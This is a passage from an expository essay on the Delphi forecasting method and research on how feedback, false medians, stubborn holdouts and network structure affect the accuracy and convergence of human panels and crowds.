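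This behavior has made the panel more accurate if the true value is 100, but less accurate if it is 40. The group's mean always moves toward the holdouts' mean, and it cannot pass it unless the swingers' mean moves beyond the old group mean. Barring that, the group is certain to improve if the holdouts' mean is closer to the truth than the old group mean. In the experiments, the holdouts tended to be more accurate in the first round than both the swingers and the whole group.

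This doesn't prove that the holdouts knew more. People near the median have little reason to move, and the median is usually closer to the truth than outlying answers, so some holdouts may have been accurate and stayed put because they started near the middle. Later studies of panels and crowds tested whether people who stand firm are better informed. Holdouts can gain a great deal of influence even if they aren't. If the same people in the example panel refused to move for many rounds, everyone would end at 90, whether the holdouts were experts or merely stubborn.

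Dalkey believed this model explained only part of the improvement. The whole group was more accurate than the holdouts on 94 questions in the first round and on 125 in the second. He argued that convergence alone couldn't have caused this, because holdouts who start more accurate than the group would stay more accurate. That is wrong when the truth lies between the holdouts' mean and the group's. If the true value in the example is 78, the holdouts are off by 12. The group's error falls from 18 to about 5, so it overtakes the holdouts even though the swingers only moved to the group's mean. The rise from 94 to 125 is therefore not evidence that anything besides convergence took place.

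### The two pulls

Dalkey had more direct evidence of a second process. He sorted the students' answers by their distance from the median and from the truth, then measured how far the students moved. Distance from the median had a much stronger effect, but among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. Dalkey compared the two effects to physical forces and called them the pull of the median and the pull of the true. The students seemed to have information they had not used in their first answers, and feedback brought it out, though Dalkey could not explain how.

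The truth can't influence someone who doesn't know it, so the second effect must have some other cause. Students with worse answers probably knew less about the question, and may have deferred more readily for that reason. That would help the group, but it could happen without any hidden information coming out.

The students' habit of guessing too low may also explain the improvement. Dalkey and Brown examined 148 almanac medians that changed. Of the 110 that had started too low, 78 improved, while 28 of the 38 that had started too high got worse. The medians mostly rose in both groups, and since most had started too low, a general upward drift would look like movement toward the truth. But this can't explain every improvement. In a later experiment, UCLA students made forecasts that the researchers could check within about six months, and most of the medians that changed improved, whether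 they had started too high (14 of 18) or too low (31 of 41).

Because respondents tended to guess low, the researchers also had an easier way to improve accuracy. *Group Judgment Technology* reports that taking the 63rd percentile instead of the median reduced the average error by about 30% in answers from earlier experiments. Showing the control groups their median and quartiles and asking again had reduced it by 4 or 5%.

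### Why later agreement is weaker evidence

In the first round, close agreement was a useful sign of accuracy. The average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, measured by their standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. This held for averages over many questions, but the correlation across individual questions was only 0.26. Dalkey found that the students' average rating of their own confidence or competence on a question also helped predict the group's error, although selecting the students with the highest ratings never produced a group more accurate than the whole. When the answers were close together and the average rating was high, the average error was only 0.14 on the logarithmic scale, or about 15%.

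After feedback, the spread of answers fell much more than the error. For any given spread, the error was larger in the second round than in the first, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". Dalkey and Brown found the same with forecasts. The ratio of error to standard deviation fell on only three of 32 questions and rose by a median factor of 1.8 on the rest.

Suppose that a spread of 1 normally goes with an error of 0.7 in the first round, and that the spread narrows to 0.5 after feedback. At the first-round ratio of error to spread, the expected error would be 0.35. If that ratio has risen by a factor of 1.8, the expected error is 0.63, so the panel's disagreement has halved but its error has fallen by only a tenth. The panelists answered separately in the first round but all drew on the same feedback in the second, so the closeness of their second-round answers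 partly reflects that feedback.

Dalkey hoped that telling students only their own percentile in the group would weaken the pull of the median, since they would have no number to aim for. He and his colleagues tested this and found no improvement over showing the median and quartiles. A second round was also most likely to do harm when the group's first answer was already close to the truth. Such answers got worse on average, so Dalkey suggested skipping the second round when an organizer could identify them. Sackman remained unconvinced by the whole program, and RAND's 1974 review still judged conventional Delphi to be scientifically unvalidated.

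### Value judgments

Organizations also used Delphi to choose goals, for instance by asking managers to divide 100 points among a company's objectives. No almanac contains the right division, so the accuracy test does not apply. Dalkey observed that managers who draw up such a list would not accept that any other list was just as good, and therefore seem to presume that theirs is in some sense correct. The memorandum then sets out three things to expect if a correct judgment exists:

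1. Individual answers should have a reasonable distribution, for example one that is neither flat nor U-shaped.
2. Answers should converge after feedback.
3. Two highly similar groups should usually reach similar answers and move in the same direction between rounds.

In a footnote to the second, Dalkey mentions some evidence that people converge very little when they are only saying how they feel about a question.

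The basic argument isn't circular, because its prediction could fail and does in the case described in the footnote. But a successful prediction supports a hypothesis only if success would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. Dalkey's own experiments give reason to expect convergence whether or not a correct answer exists, because the students moved toward the median much more than they moved toward the truth. Suppose panels converge 95% of the time when a correct answer exists and 90% of the time when none does. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a correct answer existed should raise that to only 51% after seeing a panel converge.

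However, one of Dalkey's reasons for the second expectation is circular. He argued that if the group is trying to estimate a correct judgment, its members should respond to the additional information in the feedback. But other managers' point allocations are information about the correct allocation only if there is one. Otherwise, they only show what the other managers prefer. A manager may still move toward them to reach a settlement, like the friends choosing a restaurant in the discussion of Lehrer and Wagner. Interpreting this movement as learning about the correct answer assumes that a correct answer exists.

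The footnote suggests that people do not converge on every kind of question, but whether they converge may depend only on what kind of question they think it is. Someone reporting a feeling has no reason to revise it after hearing how others feel, whereas someone who believes there is a single right answer does. Convergence would then be evidence that the panelists believed there was a right answer, and they could be as mistaken as Sherif's participants, who believed the light was moving.

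The footnote could also make the hypothesis impossible to refute. If a panel failed to converge, an organizer could decide that the question had been purely personal after all. Organizers can prevent this only by classifying the questions before the first round.

The other two expectations have similar problems. People's preferred room temperatures might form a single peak even if no temperature is correct. The third expectation amounts to a rerun test, which is more demanding, but requiring the groups to be highly similar weakens it. Two groups of students at the same university may agree on what makes a good education because they have had much the same education. Agreement between groups with very different backgrounds would be stronger evidence.

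*Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments* (Dalkey and Rourke, 1971) tested these expectations. Two groups of UCLA students listed and rated the values they considered important to higher education and the quality of life. The distributions were generally single-peaked, the groups' ratings correlated highly, and answers converged about as much as they did on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi was suitable for value judgments as well as facts. Their results are good evidence that students will answer such questions and that similar students will give similar answers. But a shared background and a tendency to move toward the median could have produced the same results even if no correct ratings existed.

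## Delphi panels given false feedback, and the charge of specious consensus

If panelists move toward the median whether or not a question has a correct answer, an organizer should be able to shift their answers by reporting a false median. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) lists three studies that tried this by showing Delphi panels invented first-round results. In all three, the mean second-round answer moved toward the invented figure. OBrien concluded that organizers can use Delphi to guide opinion as well as to collect it.

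In one of these studies, Cyphert and Gant collected opinions on teacher education and misreported the panel's rating of an item they had planted in the questionnaire. OBrien reports which way the ratings moved, but not how far. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer described another of the three studies round by round in Linstone and Turoff's handbook.

### A false rating for construction costs

The panel was a class of 21 people studying transportation planning. They considered a hypothetical two-mile transport link between a city center and its new suburbs. The link might run through a park, a historic district or a low-income neighborhood. The class proposed 77 objectives, which the organizers grouped into nine goals. The class then rated each goal's importance on a nine-point scale. Between rounds, everyone saw the mean and a histogram of the ratings for each goal.

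After the first round, the organizers altered the histogram for one goal, minimizing operating and construction costs, so that its mean appeared much lower than it was. They chose this goal because it was important and the class seemed to agree on it, so the false result would surprise people. The altered histogram came with no written reasons.

Scheibe and colleagues thought a panelist could ignore the false feedback, move toward the false mean, or exaggerate in the opposite direction to pull the group back. In the second round, a number of people lowered their ratings. The organizers then showed the class its real second-round ratings, and in the third round the ratings were distributed much as they had been in the first, though slightly lower. They were still slightly lower in the fourth round, five days later.

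The lasting change was small. The mean rating fell from 6.14 in the first round to 5.86 in the fourth, as it would if six people each lowered their rating by one point. The means of two other goals changed by more than twice as much over the same period with accurate feedback, so the false histogram may not have caused the final difference. The temporary shift in the second round is better evidence that the histogram influenced people.

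### Stopping when answers are stable

Scheibe and colleagues also objected to the usual way of deciding when a Delphi is finished. Many organizers declare consensus when the answers fall within a set range, for instance when the interquartile range is at most two units on a ten-unit scale. If a panel divides into two camps, an organizer using this rule would record a failure or run more rounds, even though the division might be the most useful result. They proposed stopping when the distribution of answers no longer changes much, whatever its shape. Their measure has four steps:

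1. Count how many panelists chose each rating in two successive rounds.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two counts for each rating, and add up these differences.
3. Divide by two, because a person who changes their rating lowers one count and raises another.
4. Divide by the number of panelists.

For the goal of making the facility as safe as possible, the differences between the first two rounds added up to 12. Half of that is 6, or 28.6% of the 21 panelists. The differences between the second and third rounds added up to 4, which gives 9.5%. Scheibe and colleagues treated anything below 15% as stable, because about 15% of the people who had already chosen the most common rating changed their rating between rounds anyway. They acknowledged that no statistical theory supported this cutoff.

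Suppose ten panelists rate a goal at 2, ten others rate it at 8, and nobody changes their rating in the next round. Because the ratings are stable, the organizer stops and reports the split. An organizer who insisted on agreement would keep asking, which would give both groups more chances to be drawn toward the median.

However, the measure compares histograms, so it shows no change if one panelist moves from 3 to 7 and another moves from 7 to 3. Answers can also stabilize before the effect of misleading feedback has worn off. The ratings for construction costs changed by 38% between the first two rounds, the most of any goal, and by 14% between the next two, just within the limit for stability. Even if every later move reversed an earlier one, the third-round histogram still differed from the first by at least 24%, or five people out of 21. Some of that may have been ordinary movement,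 since the ratings for another goal changed by 33% between the second and third rounds with honest feedback. Either way, the organizers could have stopped under the rule while the answers were still well short of returning to where they started.

### Sackman's charge

Sackman thought that even Delphi's ordinary, honest feedback was a form of suggestion. In the 1974 report, he counted agreement as authentic consensus only when people reached it by "mutual education through increased information and the adversary process" and so understood the issues better. Changes of opinion that came mainly from seeing the group's statistics didn't count.

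Sackman's definition is stricter than the definition of real agreement used so far. Suppose a panelist correctly judges that the others know more, adopts their median and ends up closer to the truth. The panelist has taken in relevant information, because the others' answers are evidence, but hasn't learned why the new answer is better. By Sackman's definition, a panel of such people would have reached a specious consensus even if its answer was excellent.

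Sackman argued that reporting the current median effectively tells panelists the "correct" answer, because they know the organizer will publish the final medians as the best estimates. Sackman also concluded from Dalkey's experiments that showing the median alone produced as much consensus as showing it with reasons. If so, the reasons did not bring the answers together.

Holding out also takes time. Sackman wrote that by the third or fourth round, anyone who still disagrees threatens everyone with "yet another tedious run through the same items", and even stubborn panelists may give in to avoid it. This pressure can exist even when the holdout is anonymous. Panelists can also leave. O'Brien cites one study that lost about 80% of its panel and two others with response rates of about 30%. These figures show that many people found the process too burdensome to finish, but not whether those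 who left were mainly dissenters.

Sackman also doubted that panelists had much knowledge to pool. In Baran's study of future home information services, first-round estimates of the average transaction in a cashless society ranged from one cent to $100. Estimates of the service's market penetration five years after its mass introduction ranged from 5% to 90%. Sackman compared such questions to inkblots, onto which people project what they already think. As a panelist in a Bell Canada study, Sackman answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and told the organizer that such quick judgments deserved no confidence.

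The factor of 10,000 is less damaging than it seems, because it depends only on the highest and lowest answers. Answers to Dalkey's almanac questions often varied as widely, yet feedback improved more medians than it worsened. The range does show that the panelists disagreed enormously before they saw each other's answers. If a final report leaves out the first round, as Sackman said most did, readers can't tell how much of the agreement developed after it.

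### Trust or conformity

A panelist who trusts the feedback would also move toward a false median, sometimes all the way. Suppose 21 equally skilled people estimate a quantity, and their errors are independent and unbiased. Each does best by adopting the mean of all their answers. If the organizer secretly replaces that mean with an invented number, ideal reasoners who trust the organizer will all adopt the invented number and agree perfectly after one round, without any social pressure.

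The transportation class was rating priorities, so this reasoning doesn't apply directly. A member who wanted to keep costs low might defer to classmates with more experience, compromise to help the group settle on a plan, or see no reason to change their ratings.

In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked panelists with more than enough mathematical training to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, a task with definite answers, and gave them deceptive figures as the group's response. Most panelists tended to move toward these figures. The effect grew stronger with repetition, and the panelists' confidence in their answers generally rose. Tolon concluded that expertise in a subject isn't enough to make someone a good Delphi panelist.

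Tolon considered the movement unwarranted, but a panelist who believed that several equally trained people had reached a different answer had good reason to reconsider. Moving further in the same direction after seeing nearly the same figure again is harder to defend. A panelist who has already given the group's answer its proper weight learns little from the repetition and may be counting the same evidence twice. The further move is partly excusable, because a group that keeps its answer after a second look provides slightly stronger evidence than one that has looked only once.

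The rise in confidence is a practical problem whatever caused it. In Dalkey's first rounds, close agreement and high self-ratings were signs of a small error. After several rounds of false feedback, a panel might well show both even though it had moved toward an invented number, and an organizer might then take its answer to be accurate.

Experimenters can separate the possible causes by changing what panelists believe about the figure, or what it costs them to disagree.

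| Change to the experiment | Panelists who trust the group | Panelists who give in to pressure | Panelists who are anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell them the group is poorly informed | Move less | Move as before | Move as before |
| Let them disagree without writing reasons or facing more rounds | Move as before | Move less | Move as before |
| Tell them the figure is a random number | Don't move | Don't move | Still move |

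Real panelists may do all three at once, so the results would show how much each cause contributes rather than sort people into types. A private retest would also help identify people who gave in only to finish the exercise.

Without such variations, the existing studies offer only hints. Scheibe and colleagues gave their class a questionnaire after the Delphi. Those whose third-round ratings were closest to the most common ones tended to report more difficulty exchanging ideas through the feedback and less satisfaction with the process. The opposite would be more likely if the feedback had persuaded them. The researchers suspected that anonymity had let some participants capitulate "only on paper" while keeping their original views. However, the class was small and they tested many correlations, so a few could have arisen by chance.

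The class's partial recovery from the false feedback also suggests that people had kept their first opinions. If everyone had just moved their latest rating the same fraction of the way toward the group's latest mean, that mean would have stayed where the false histogram had moved it. Scheibe and colleagues thought that many people returned to their original ratings because these no longer looked far from the group's. A wish to fit in could explain this, but panelists who trusted the group's judgment would do the same, because the true second-round ratings gave them new evidence that the group valued the goal more highly than they had been told.

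O'Brien also reports two studies in which convergence tended to weaken as the time between rounds grew. This fits Sackman's account slightly better than the idea that panelists had learned something, since people may remember a good reason longer than a number, though they can forget reasons too.

Delphi's defenders could reply that anonymity removes most of the pressure to conform, but the evidence on this is indirect. According to OBrien, 13 of 19 studies that compared signed and unsigned questionnaires found no difference in the answers, and most of the other six reported a difference of little practical importance. Perhaps people answer honestly even when they sign their names, in which case anonymity removes little pressure. These comparisons also don't measure the pressure from seeing the group's median, which anonymous panelists still see.

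### The replies

Sackman's report angered Delphi's supporters, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses in 1975. OBrien reports that Olaf Helmer, who had helped develop the method at RAND, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception. Helmer accepted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and called for more research on how to collect judgments. Another commentator, Twiss, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but had some credence because RAND had published them.

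Twiss had a point about the evidence. Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice", but had examined about 150 of several hundred studies and described the unreliability of most Delphi results as suggested, not proven. Sackman did not systematically compare Delphi with competing methods, yet recommended that governments and companies stop using it until experiments had established its principles.

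OBrien's review does not consistently support Helmer's claim that the experiments showed Delphi to be slightly better than other procedures. In one comparison, Delphi produced more accurate estimates than committees or ordinary questionnaires, and in another it produced more and better ideas than face-to-face groups. But when Miner compared three methods on a problem that needed a technically sound solution, Delphi came last for quality. Sackman also objected to Campbell's forecasting experiment, one of the main results in Delphi's favor, because the face-to-face groups had no leader and had to discuss each economic index for a fixed time. A real committee would probably have organized itself better. Even if Delphi did outperform committees, that wouldn't refute the charge of specious consensus, because committees can pressure their members too.

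Dalkey's accuracy data count against part of the charge. If panelists had merely followed suggestion, as Sherif's participants did in the dark room, their medians should have been as likely to move away from the truth as toward it, unless a shared bias happened to push them in the right direction. In the main comparison, most changes brought the median closer to the truth. But the spread of the answers fell much more than the error did, so the data also support a milder version of Sackman's criticism, that a panel's final agreement makes it look better informed than it is.

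The same experiments cannot show that panelists came to understand the questions better, which Sackman's definition requires. The clearest gain came when Dalkey and colleagues gave students a relevant fact along with the median and quartiles. An experiment that combined a true fact with a false median could show whether panelists follow the fact or the median when the two conflict.

In criticizing Delphi's use of experts, Sackman emphasized that expert and lay panels often gave indistinguishable results. This evidence also weakens the comparison with Sherif. In one of the clearest cases in OBrien, Rescher ran a Delphi in which 58 senior scientists and science administrators judged how technological change would affect American values. Welty repeated it with identical questions and procedures, using 192 engineering students, and later ran it again with 43 sociology students. Neither student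 panel differed significantly from the experts. In another study, 26 experts and 25 housewives gave very similar forecasts about communication services in the home.

Sherif's groups settled on different norms because nothing in the dark room favored one distance over another. If Delphi agreement were equally arbitrary, separate panels should also have reached different answers. Their answers were similar, which suggests that they reflected something the panels shared, either knowledge or merely the same popular ideas about the future. The panels may also have already agreed in the first round, in which case the similarity of their final answers is little evidence of what the feedback did.

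## Who changes their answer between rounds: studies of panels and crowds

Members of a panel can end with similar answers because feedback brought them together or because they agreed from the start. To find out which, researchers have to follow individual panelists from one round to the next. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, argued that Delphi research should focus mainly on these individual changes. They saw shortcomings in earlier work that compared whole procedures, and wanted to know what makes panelists change their judgments and which panelists are likely to do so. Other researchers later asked similar questions about crowds whose members saw one another's estimates.

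### Do better-informed panelists hold still?

The "theory of errors" is one explanation of how Delphi could improve accuracy. According to this theory, panelists who know less move toward the group while those who know more keep their answers, so the group's answer shifts toward the better informed. Dalkey divided the RAND students into holdouts and swingers, and the theory adds that holdouts know more than swingers.

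Rowe and Wright had groups forecast economic and political events under three conditions that varied whether panelists received feedback and what kind. Panelists also rated their confidence, their expertise and how desirable they found the outcomes. Forecasts became more accurate in all three conditions, including the no-feedback control, so feedback can't have caused all of the improvement. Rowe and Wright concluded that the results generally supported the theory of errors, although the three conditions seemed to produce similar outcomes through different processes.

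*the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of Delphi research, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Panelists either tried again with no feedback, saw means and medians, or saw other panelists' reasons without averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons, even though they changed their forecasts less often, so each change must have helped more on average. RAND's students had gained nothing from reasons in 1968, but reasons may help more in forecasting an election, where one panelist may know of a poll that the others missed.

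Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, later studied majority influence, expertise and confidence. According to Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, that study found that both statistical feedback and arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback. This is better evidence for feedback than the 1996 result, though it doesn't show whether panelists understood the arguments or just followed them.

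In 2011, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues studied people forecasting Australian rules football to find out whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or only more alike. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports that the football study supported the idea that less confident people change their opinions more. That would help a panel if confidence tracked knowledge, but in Dalkey's self-ratings it hardly did. The 2023 paper also cites the football study as an example of a live panel in which people's reasons were sometimes not very persuasive.

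### A majority against every answer

Studies of live panels need many participants. Bolger and colleagues calculated that comparing panels of five and nine people with reasonable statistical power would take 60 panels of each size, or 840 people. They instead showed each participant answers that other people had given earlier, so one participant could stand in for a whole panel. The same comparison would then take 120 people, plus perhaps 60 to supply the answers.

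In one experiment, 30 people answered ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and gave their reasons. Another 252 people then answered the same questions, giving a reason and a confidence rating. They were shown between 6 and 18 of the earlier answers, with the reasons, and could revise their own. Whether a participant had answered yes or no, two-thirds of the answers they saw were the opposite.

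Participants rarely changed their answers, revising only slightly more than one in ten even in the condition with the most changes. Varying the size of the simulated panel and the diversity of the reasons had no detectable effect on accuracy. Unlike in the football study, confidence did not predict who changed. People who scored higher on a test of actively open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, changed their answers more often.

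Participants switched from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong, though on one question switches to the wrong answer were clearly more common. This result is more favorable to the theory of errors than it first appears, because most participants started with the right answer on eight of the ten questions and were evenly split on the other two. Suppose 65 of 100 people are right, and five from each side switch. The number of right answers stays the same, but 14% of the people who were wrong have switched, compared with only 8% of those who were right.

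Participants saw a majority against their own answer whether they were right or wrong, so this false feedback contained no information about the truth. If wrong participants did switch more readily, they must have been less sure of their answers in some way the confidence ratings missed, or the reasons for the right answer must have been slightly better. Honest feedback might have produced a net gain, since the majority would usually have been right.

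The low rate of change also counts against the idea that panelists will follow any majority. Asch's students gave the majority's wrong answer more than a third of the time, but to disagree they had to speak up in front of others. Bolger and colleagues' participants sat alone with a written list. They could also only keep or reverse their answer, whereas someone estimating a number can move part of the way. Bolger and colleagues noted that real Delphi surveys usually produce much more change, and suspected that their task or participants explained the difference.

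### Crowds that see one another's numbers

Numerical estimates show how much it can matter when people only partly change their answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students at ETH Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them to estimate six quantities. Each student answered every question five times in an isolated cubicle and earned money for estimates within 40% of the truth, with closer estimates earning more. Between rounds, the students saw the group's arithmetic mean on two of the questions and all 12 members' estimates on another two. On the remaining two, they saw only their own last answer.

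The students' first estimates were mostly too low, with a few enormous guesses on top.

| Quantity | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density of Switzerland (per km²) | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Growth in Zurich's population, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
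| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21.3% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, where the mean corresponds to the geometric mean, the figure was 77.1%. Lorenz and colleagues therefore scored the groups by their geometric means.

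With feedback, the spread of the estimates fell sharply, but the groups' error fell only slightly and not significantly. Without feedback, neither changed much. The slight fall in error may have been an accident of the design. All six geometric means were below the truth and all six arithmetic means were above it, so showing students the arithmetic mean pulled their estimates up toward the truth. The same feedback would not have helped a panel that tended to guess too high.

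Lorenz and colleagues also measured how close the truth was to the middle of the 12 estimates when ranked by size. It is most central when it lies between the sixth and seventh. After feedback, a range starting from the middle had to extend about one estimate further on each side to include the truth than in the control condition. Yet the students who received feedback became more certain of their estimates than those who received none. They probably treated the others' answers as evidence. A wish to fit in is unlikely to explain their revisions, because they answered privately and earned nothing by agreeing.

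Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that seeing others' answers had made individual students more accurate and increased their earnings. In *Reply to Farrell* (2011), Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that it follows from an identity:

average squared individual error = squared error of the group's mean + variance of the answers.

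In the example where five people answered 20, 40, 60, 90 and 200 and the truth was 100, the average squared error is 4,340. The mean is 82, so its squared error is 324, and the variance of the answers is the remaining 4,016. If the organizer reports the mean and everyone adopts it, the variance drops to zero and the average squared error drops to 324. The typical individual is now far more accurate, but the group's answer is still 82.

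Farrell and the Zurich researchers therefore disagreed mainly about whose accuracy matters. A student who acts on their own estimate gains from seeing the others' estimates, but a government that averages figures from 12 advisers gains nothing when they see each other's answers, and it loses the warning that a wide spread would have given. The students' rise in confidence was partly deserved, because each was rating their own estimate, and those estimates had improved. That confidence becomes misleading when someone else treats 12 confident, similar answers as 12 independent opinions.

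*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2020) also found that individual accuracy improved much more than collective accuracy in every condition. The group's small gain came partly from an asymmetry in how participants used what they saw, which moved their second estimates upward and offset some of their tendency to guess low. As with Dalkey's medians, this kind of upward shift can improve a group's answer without anyone learning about the quantity being estimated.

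### Discussion and its effects

The students in Lorenz and colleagues' study saw numbers from their group but could not explain their answers to one another. Gürçay and colleagues suspected that this was why the groups had not improved, so they let people talk. They asked undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, such as the height of the tallest building and the share of Americans who pay no income tax. Some participants answered twice alone. Others answered alone, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then answered again privately. During the chat, they could see everyone's first estimate. Each condition had between 92 and 96 participants.

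People who had talked improved on 12 of the 16 questions, whether the researchers paid them for their own accuracy or for their group's, while people working alone did not improve significantly on any. On the height of the tallest building (2,723 feet), the median individual error fell from 2,093 to 948 feet among those paid for group accuracy. On the income tax question, where the correct answer was 49.5%, the error did not fall at all. It stayed above 30 percentage points after discussion, or 33 in the groups paid individually.

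Gürçay and colleagues applied the same tests to the Zurich data, found that feedback had helped there too, and concluded that the two experiments were consistent. But their tests compared the errors of individual participants, which fall when people converge, even if the group's answer does not improve. So the reanalysis confirms Farrell's point without refuting the one made by Lorenz and colleagues.

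The experiment can't show that reasons caused the improvement either, because every group that talked also saw everyone's numbers. Three raters sorted the lines of chat into categories. Groups were more accurate when members made and changed more estimates, but offering information that others might lack did not significantly predict accuracy. The raters agreed only moderately, and the categories together explained about 3% of the variation, so this is weak evidence either way. Gürçay and colleagues cite a cleaner comparison by Best (1974), in which a Delphi group that received statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that received only statistics.

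The two experiments also conflict less than they seem to on confidence, because they measured it differently. Lorenz and colleagues' students reported how certain they were of an estimate. Gürçay and colleagues found no systematic rise in confidence, but they asked people in the discussion groups how many other members would do worse than them, and someone who thinks the whole group has improved has no reason to raise that number.

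The results were clearer on who changed their estimates. On 12 of the 16 questions, the person with the best first estimate in a group changed less than the others, and on all 16 the person with the worst changed more. This fits the theory of errors, but it has the same weakness as Dalkey's comparison of holdouts and swingers. The worst estimate is usually far from the group's median, and that distance may explain why the person moved. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017) reports experiments in France and Japan in which people were more sensitive to influence the further they were from the group. However, when Dalkey allowed for distance from the median, he still found that people further from the truth moved more.

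### When stubbornness becomes influence

If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the group's mean, the mean does not change. It can improve only if people move by different fractions. Suppose that in every round, each person moves their own fixed fraction m of the way toward the current mean. The group then ends at a weighted mean of its first answers, with weights proportional to 1/m. Someone who moves a tenth of the way each round counts five times as much as someone who moves half the way. The weights are proportional to 1/m because the sum of everyone's answers, each divided by that person's m, stays the same from round to round. Each round adds to this sum the gap between the mean and every person's answer, and those gaps sum to zero.

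In the example of five people, if the person who said 90 moves only a tenth of the way toward the group average each round while everyone else moves half the way, the group ends at about 86 instead of 82, closer to the true value of 100. If the person who said 40 is the one who moves a tenth of the way, the group ends at about 63. The person who moved less had more influence in both cases, but this helped the group only when that person was accurate.

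In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested how network structure affects group estimates of quantities such as the calories in a meal. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network (where everyone had an equal voice), a centralized network (where some had much more influence) or a control condition. Group estimates improved in the decentralized networks but became less accurate in the centralized ones, according to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

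In an equal network, the people who change their answers least have the most influence, so we would expect the group to improve reliably if accurate people tend to keep their answers. In a centralized network, a person's position in the network can outweigh this effect, whether or not that person is accurate.

Accurate people may keep their answers for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, though. The French and Japanese experiments sorted participants into five stable personality types according to how they responded to others' estimates. Someone who always ignores the group will do so even on questions they know nothing about. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to influence to improve on the crowd's plain average. An organizer could do that safely only after checking, on questions with known answers, that the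 more resistant people in that population were also more accurate.

Equal networks don't always come out ahead. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalyzed data from four experiments, including those of Lorenz, Gürçay and Becker and their colleagues. The data covered 2,885 people in 99 groups and 54 estimation tasks. In their model, one person has extra influence, and the group's answer is

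ω × that person's first estimate + (1 − ω) × the mean of all first estimates,

where ω runs from 0, for complete equality, to 1, for a dictator. They found that the best structure depended on the first estimates. When these followed a roughly symmetrical bell curve, equal influence gave smaller errors. When a few huge guesses stretched the curve to the right, as in most of the tasks, concentrated influence did.

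The Zurich estimates of population density show why. Their arithmetic mean was 2,644, mainly because of a few extreme answers. If a student who said 130 had gained a third of the influence, the group's answer would have dropped to about 1,806, which is closer to the true 184. But the problem is mostly the arithmetic mean. The median of the same estimates was 130, so an organizer who reported it would have done far better without giving anyone extra influence. Almaatouq and colleagues also note that their theory concerns how often concentrated influence gives the closer answer, not the average size of the error. A randomly chosen dictator beats a distorted mean most of the time, but occasionally the person chosen is one who gave an extreme answer, and the error is then much larger.

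### Tricky questions

Even a skewed set of estimates usually contains many reasonable ones, but a crowd does worse when most of its members share the same mistake. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2016) studied such cases with 52 students at the University of Auckland. The students answered each of five questions ten times. Between rounds, they saw how many of their neighbors in a network had chosen each option, but not who had chosen it or why.

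The options were the right answer, which earned 10 tokens; one wrong answer, which earned nothing; and "I am not sure", which earned 6. To earn the most on average, a student should therefore have given a definite answer only if they thought it more than 60% likely to be right. This let the researchers distinguish difficult questions, which many students could not answer correctly at first, from tricky ones, which many answered confidently and wrongly.

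One of the tricky questions was a well-known puzzle: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but it is tempting to say 100. The trickiest question was Wason's card puzzle, a test of reasoning about if-then rules that most people fail.

The researchers expected two of the factual questions to be difficult but not tricky, and they were. For one of these, everyone knew that the experimenters had given one member of the group the answer, which nobody else could know. The sensible strategy was to say "I am not sure", wait for a definite answer, and copy it. Agreement reached that way would be real, even though nobody explained anything, because one person's knowledge would have spread to the rest.

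Copying the majority can spread a mistake when a question is tricky. Suppose each of 11 people independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority is then right about 75% of the time, so copying it improves a person's odds. If a tempting error lowers each person's chance to 40%, a majority is right only about 25% of the time. People who copy can't easily tell which kind of question they are facing.

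The Auckland students' first answers largely determined whether they learned. Those who began with the right answer were right about 90% of the time in later rounds. By the tenth round, about half of those who began unsure were right, compared with about a quarter of those who began with the wrong answer. Most of the learning thus came from students who began unsure. Girard and colleagues found that the group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, and that influence made confident errors worse. Characteristics of the question mattered more than those of the participants.

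Students in the Auckland study also followed others on the purely logical questions, which anyone could in principle have worked out alone. In open discussion, someone who solves such a puzzle can often convince the rest by showing the solution. The Auckland format ruled this out. A student who thought the answer was 100 minutes saw only that some neighbors had chosen the other option, which the student had already considered and rejected.

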